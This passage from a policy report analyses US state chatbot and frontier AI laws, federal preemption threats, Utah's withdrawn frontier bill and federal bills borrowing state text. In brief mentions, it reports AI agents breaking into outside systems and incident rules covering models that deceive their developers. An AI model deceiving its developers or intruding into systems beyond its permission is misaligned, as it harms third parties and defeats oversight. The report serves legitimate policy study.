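Idaho's customer-service exemption follows California's almost word for word, but California exempts bots used only for "productivity and analysis related to source information", while Idaho exempts those used only for "productivity purposes, or analysis". A company could argue that an assistant sold for work is exempt in Idaho even if it doesn't analyze any sources.

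### Did legislatures with fewer staff copy more closely?

Idaho and Nebraska kept most of the template, while Hawaii replaced the central definition and many of the duties. Idaho's legislature is part-time, Nebraska's is in NCSL's middle group, and Hawaii's is full-time. This pattern fits the older finding that legislatures with fewer staff copy simple bills more closely. Iowa, also in the middle group, kept the template's structure but reworded many of its clauses.

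Party is an equally good explanation. Republicans may have kept the template because they liked its light rules, while Hawaii's Democrats wanted stricter ones. Rhode Island, which has a part-time legislature and a Democratic majority, apparently didn't use the template at all.

The evidence on mistakes is more mixed. Idaho's law defines "visual depiction" but never uses the term. Arizona's legislators removed this leftover definition from their version. Idaho's crisis protocol also omits self-harm, which every other version of the template mentions, but that could be a drafting slip or a choice.

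One clause of Nebraska's law omits the word "Safety" from the law's name. The same clause protects a model developer when another company provides a chatbot "for such developer". Read literally, that covers only a contractor working for the developer, though the clause was presumably meant to cover an independent company that builds on the developer's model. Both mistakes were in the introduced bill and remained after the committee amended the clause.

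Hawaii's law applies to a company that "develops and makes available" a companion chatbot. If one company builds the chatbot and another offers it to the public under its own brand, the law covers neither, because neither does both. Idaho and Nebraska started with the same wording but dropped "develops", so the company offering the chatbot is responsible in those states.

Hawaii's negotiators also removed a duty to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, which the first version had copied from California. The final law requires operators to prevent encouragement of serious injury "to another person" but not encouragement of self-harm, though they must still report on their protocols against the latter. A full-time legislature that rewrites a bill heavily can therefore introduce gaps that a closer copy would have avoided.

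Idaho and Nebraska may not have found the error through careful reading, since the correction arrived with the other matching amendments. A lobbyist who follows a template from state to state can do some of the work of a legislature's own lawyers, but will mainly fix the problems that bother the client. The exemption for chatbots inside other apps stayed in.

A handful of laws can illustrate these patterns but not establish them. For a better test, researchers could score all the final texts against the template, adjust for party control, and have lawyers count the errors without knowing which state each text comes from.

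### Free speech, privacy and the right to sue

Critics question whether states may force companies to put messages into a conversation. The Future of Privacy Forum raises this concern about repeated notices and about rules that make operators report on what users say about suicide. California reduces the problem with reporting by limiting the reports to totals and protocols, with no personal information.

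Courts have said more about social media laws than about chatbot laws. The trade group NetChoice sued New York on 13 November 2026 over mental health warnings on social media. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, calls the warnings state-scripted. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* notes that a court had blocked a similar law in Colorado. But in June, a federal appeals court upheld Ohio's limits on minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis (2026), in *Netchoice stories*, attribute that ruling to "moral panic".

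A notice that a chatbot is not human should be easier to defend than a health warning, because nobody disputes the fact it states. California's required warning that companions "may not be suitable for some minors" is closer to an opinion. Companies may also argue that the chatbot's output is protected speech. In 2025, the judge in the *Garcia* case declined to accept this argument at an early stage, but the ruling didn't settle the question.

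The privacy dispute is about what an operator must know before the rules for minors apply. Bagchi told Transformer that a company can't verify a user's age "without being privacy invasive", and that even Hawaii's standard of "reasonable certainty" might push companies to collect more data. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which wants stronger AI rules, calls such standards a "technical loophole", since a company can avoid finding out. Both have a point, because companies have to monitor users' behavior to guess their ages from it, but without such guesses they will give many children the adult version.

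Arizona legislators tried to answer the privacy objection. According to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2311*, the bill barred operators from making users show digital identification unless federal law required it, limited the data an age check could collect, and ordered companies to delete the data afterwards. The Senate passed it 28–0. Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed it on 19 June because it prohibited families from suing and limited the state's own ability to act.

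Businesses generally argue that private lawsuits encourage frivolous claims. Jaisimha replies that an attorney general may lack the staff to enforce the law alone. Nebraska's committee made under-enforcement more likely by changing "shall enforce" to "may enforce". Unlike Nebraska's law, the Idaho and Hawaii laws also state that they don't support a private claim "under any other law", so a grieving family might be unable to base an ordinary injury suit on a company's violation of the chatbot law.

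California has since moved towards stricter rules. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Newsom signed a new set of child safety bills in September 2026, which includes limits on chatbot sessions. The Future of Privacy Forum had found no session limits in any of the bills it reviewed that spring. A limit on how long someone may talk to a chatbot restricts speech more directly than a notice does, so states that copy it will take on a greater legal risk.

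## Whether federal threats slowed the spread

Since 2025, Congress and the White House have repeatedly threatened to override state AI laws or to punish states that pass them. If the threats worked, states should have passed fewer or weaker laws afterwards. The effect should be smaller for chatbot laws than for frontier laws and laws on automated decisions, because the White House promised to spare rules that protect children. Federal pressure very probably stopped one frontier bill, in Utah, but there is little evidence that it stopped others. Meanwhile, members of Congress have put much of the content of state frontier laws into their own bills.

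### The threats and what came of them

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, states could not have enforced laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models or automated decision systems, though they could have kept laws that help the industry. The Senate can pass this kind of bill with a simple majority, but its rules exclude provisions that have no effect on the budget. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reports that the Senate Commerce Committee therefore made the moratorium a condition of receiving broadband grants. Negotiators later offered to shorten it to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

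The administration then turned to powers it already had. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, according to CSIS. By November, Republicans in Congress were circulating preemption language again, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

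An executive order can't cancel a state law. Congress can override a state law by statute, and a court can block one that conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, wrote four days after the order that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". The order's effect therefore depended on whether the administration would sue states or withhold money from them, and on how much legislators feared that it would.

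On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement. Under that statement, a law like Colorado's 2024 act, which the state had replaced seven weeks before the vote, would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme.

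News reports differ on what the administration did to carry out its threats. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 act, and that the state rewrote the act before a court ruled on either suit. But in a 14 June story carried by ABC News, the Associated Press found no indication that the White House had challenged a state's AI law in court or withheld money. The two accounts conflict about the lawsuit, unless the Associated Press left Colorado out because the state had already replaced its act. Neither outlet reports that any state lost funding.

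### What states did next

Legislators kept introducing AI bills. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said in June that they had introduced more bills than in 2025, and that Republicans were among the sponsors. MultiState counted 1,208 bills and 145 laws in 2025, but full-year totals for 2026 are not yet available.

At least five states passed chatbot laws in 2025, and eleven did between January and July 2026. Frontier laws are a better test of whether federal threats slowed the spread, because the White House had not promised to spare them. Only California had one when Trump signed his order. Governor Hochul signed New York's eight days later, and she signed its replacement a week after the White House asked Congress to preempt such laws. Illinois passed its law in May. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that the state was "pretty independent," and nobody in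 the Illinois House, including Republicans, voted against the bill despite the president's wishes.

Before the federal threats, states had already begun to pass narrower laws than legislators first proposed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and Youngkin vetoed Virginia's bill on automated decisions in March 2025, months before the Senate voted on the moratorium. The Associated Press attributes the narrowing to governors who thought the bills were too burdensome.

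The effect of federal threats is harder to judge in Colorado. The working group behind the state's replacement law finished its draft before xAI sued but three months after the executive order, and the order may have made the group more willing to compromise. Governor Polis had wanted changes since 2024, though, and that probably explains the replacement on its own.

Virginia also cut back a bill in 2026. Earlier versions of SB 384 would have set up licensing for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that assess AI developers. The version that became law only orders a study of the idea. Legislators may have worried about a federal response, but they often settle for a study when they can't agree on anything else.

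### Utah's frontier bill

Utah's HB 286 is the clearest case of federal pressure. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, had worked at Google. In January he proposed a substitute text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). It required frontier developers to publish safety plans and summaries of their risk assessments, much as California does, and protected whistleblowers. It also required a child protection plan. PYMNTS reports that the bill capped penalties at $1 million and that a committee approved it unanimously.

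On 12 February the White House sent Utah a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's "AI Agenda". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the memo went to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the state senate. A few days later, during debate in the state House, Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, or set it aside. Utah Public Radio (2026) reports that the bill never got a final vote. BillTrack50 records that the House filed it with the bills that had not passed on 6 March.

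The timing is strong evidence, but not proof, that the White House's objection led Snider to set the bill aside. The bill had a sponsor from the majority party and no opponents in committee until the White House objected. But a majority leader can also set a bill aside because it lacks votes or time, so Snider's explanation would be stronger evidence than the timing. The memo doesn't help settle the question, because it contained no specific objection that Fiefia could have addressed with an amendment.

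The Utah bill failed despite its child protection plan. The law firm Mintz (2026) notes that the wording of the executive order had suggested child safety laws might be exempt. Other Utah bills on chatbots and deepfakes advanced in the same session, according to News From The States, so the White House probably objected to the frontier duties. Legislators elsewhere might conclude that a chatbot bill is safe from federal opposition, but that adding child safety provisions to a frontier bill won't prevent that opposition.

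The most likely reason federal pressure worked in Utah but failed in Illinois is that Republicans lead Utah and Democrats lead Illinois. A Republican leader has more to lose from defying a Republican president, while a Democrat may gain from it. If the same is true in other states, federal threats will confine frontier AI laws to Democratic states. This would strengthen the pattern DellaVigna and Kim found in older policies, where states increasingly follow others controlled by the same party.

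### Why the dates can't settle it

Other things changed at the same time as federal policy. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the debate afterwards, including among Trump's officials. Illinois legislators voted on SB 315 in May. They may have cared more about Mythos than about the executive order, and might have passed a stronger bill without the order.

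Public concern kept rising after most legislatures had adjourned. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that AI companies disclosed new cases of their agents breaking into outside systems, and that Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down. Florida went to court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Florida's government is Republican, so the president's opposition evidently doesn't deter every state his party runs.

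The November 2026 election also gave legislators who wanted to run on AI safety a reason to introduce bills that year, whatever the White House did. Legislative calendars distort yearly totals too, because a few legislatures hold no regular session in even-numbered years and many others carry bills over from odd-numbered years.

Totals also omit bills that legislators decided not to introduce because of a threat. For example, a tracker would not count a frontier bill that a legislator planned but dropped after reading about Utah. The threats could also have had the opposite effect, by prompting legislators to pass something before Congress could stop them.

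Because the White House promised to spare child safety laws, a better test would compare exempt bills with those that were not exempt. Researchers could measure whether each group spread more slowly after the order than before it. If only the non-exempt bills slowed down, the order would be a plausible cause. But only three frontier laws have been enacted, and lawsuits by bereaved parents helped the chatbot bills but not the frontier bills. Letters like the one to Utah and interviews with sponsors who gave up would be more useful than another count.

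### State text in federal bills

While the White House was trying to stop state laws on frontier AI, members of Congress were borrowing ideas from them. In December 2025, the office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn (R-Tenn.) outlined a bill that would require large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risk and publish reports on their models. The bill would also override state laws on the same subject.

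Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much more detailed draft on 4 June 2026. Their Great American AI Act used the states' computing threshold of 10^26 operations and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. It required a public safety framework and gave developers 15 days to report an incident, as California does, rather than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow.

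In July they introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. California's law tells large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) has "write, implement, comply with, and publish". The similar wording is very unlikely to be a coincidence, especially since the summary names all three state laws.

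The federal bills also strengthened some of what they borrowed:

- **Incidents.** Under the state laws, the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it causes harm. The June draft dropped that condition, as SB 1047 and New York's first version had. It also left out models that deceive their developers, which California covers, but the July bill put them back.
- **Audits.** Illinois's auditors check whether a company follows its own framework. The July bill requires a similar yearly audit of large developers. The very largest would also need a licensed organization to assess whether their safety measures are adequate.
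- **Coverage.** A startup with $60 million in revenue escapes the main duties of the state laws. The July bill would treat it as a large developer if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.
- **Blocking a model.** The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. No state law allows this.

The borrowing was selective. The June draft omitted the ownership filings that New York and Illinois require. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

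*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty of care for developers, much like the one in the bill Newsom vetoed. The senators had published no text by mid-September.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's new task force on superintelligence gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Illinois doesn't require its first audits until 2028.

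### From a ceiling to a floor

The proposals differ most in what they would do to the laws they borrow from.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a draft by Obernolte and Trahan | Blocks laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, by Obernolte and Trahan | Bars new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
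| September 2026 | Senate talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Overrides state AI laws, to an unknown extent |
| October 2026 | Bill circulated by Anthropic | Overrides some state laws |
| November 2026 | FRONTIER Act, as revised by Trahan | Keeps stronger state laws and overrides weaker ones |
| December 2026 | MONITOR Act, by Senator Adam Schiff | Keeps stronger state laws |
| December 2026 | SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Keeps stronger state laws |

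The June draft would have affected more than frontier safety laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office that lists laws the draft would override, including a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking. According to the same document, the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws, but the bill made no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it. Chatbot laws would mostly have survived, although the Future of Privacy Forum warned that a chatbot law requiring changes to a model's training might not.

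Safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework proposed for frontier safety, but "net-negative as written" because it overrode so many state laws. The sponsors narrowed the clause in July, and the consumer group Public Knowledge then backed the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The narrower clause still seriously threatened the three frontier laws, because the official summary names them as its targets even though they were already in force and the clause barred only "new" obligations.

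Politico published a confidential copy of Anthropic's bill in October. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one before Congress, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite the preemption clause because it was "not precise enough". The bill would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

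Democrats then won the House, and Trahan's revision of 19 November adopted what she calls "floor preemption", which sets a federal minimum that states can exceed. Schiff's bill would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, so both are stricter than any state law. None of the three bills would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". None had become law by 4 December.

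A federal floor could be hard to apply. For example, a state might give developers 72 hours to report a stolen model but count only thefts that injure someone, while federal law allows 15 days and counts every theft. The state law would be stricter on the deadline but weaker on which thefts must be reported. Congress would have to say whether courts should compare whole laws or single provisions, and who decides until a court rules.

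### One national rule or state experiments

The usual argument for a single federal rule is that conflicting state duties could be expensive for a developer, which trains one model for the whole country. A federal agency can also hire specialists that few states could afford. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, quotes Trump as saying the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" in place of 50 sets of rules. Jung thinks no such standard will last without support from both parties.

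This argument is weakest for frontier laws, because the three that exist share most of their text. Chatbot laws vary much more, yet the July bill would have overridden the frontier rules and left the chatbot rules alone. The bill's supporters could reply that states may not keep agreeing on frontier rules. Minnesota's frontier bill, for example, would let people who are harmed sue and would revive wording that New York discarded.

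CSIS argues that states have served as test beds and that Congress should build on their work instead of treating it as an obstacle. So far, the states' experiments have mainly shown what governors will sign, and it isn't yet clear which duties make AI safer. If Congress copied state rules into a federal ceiling before knowing whether they work, states couldn't correct them.
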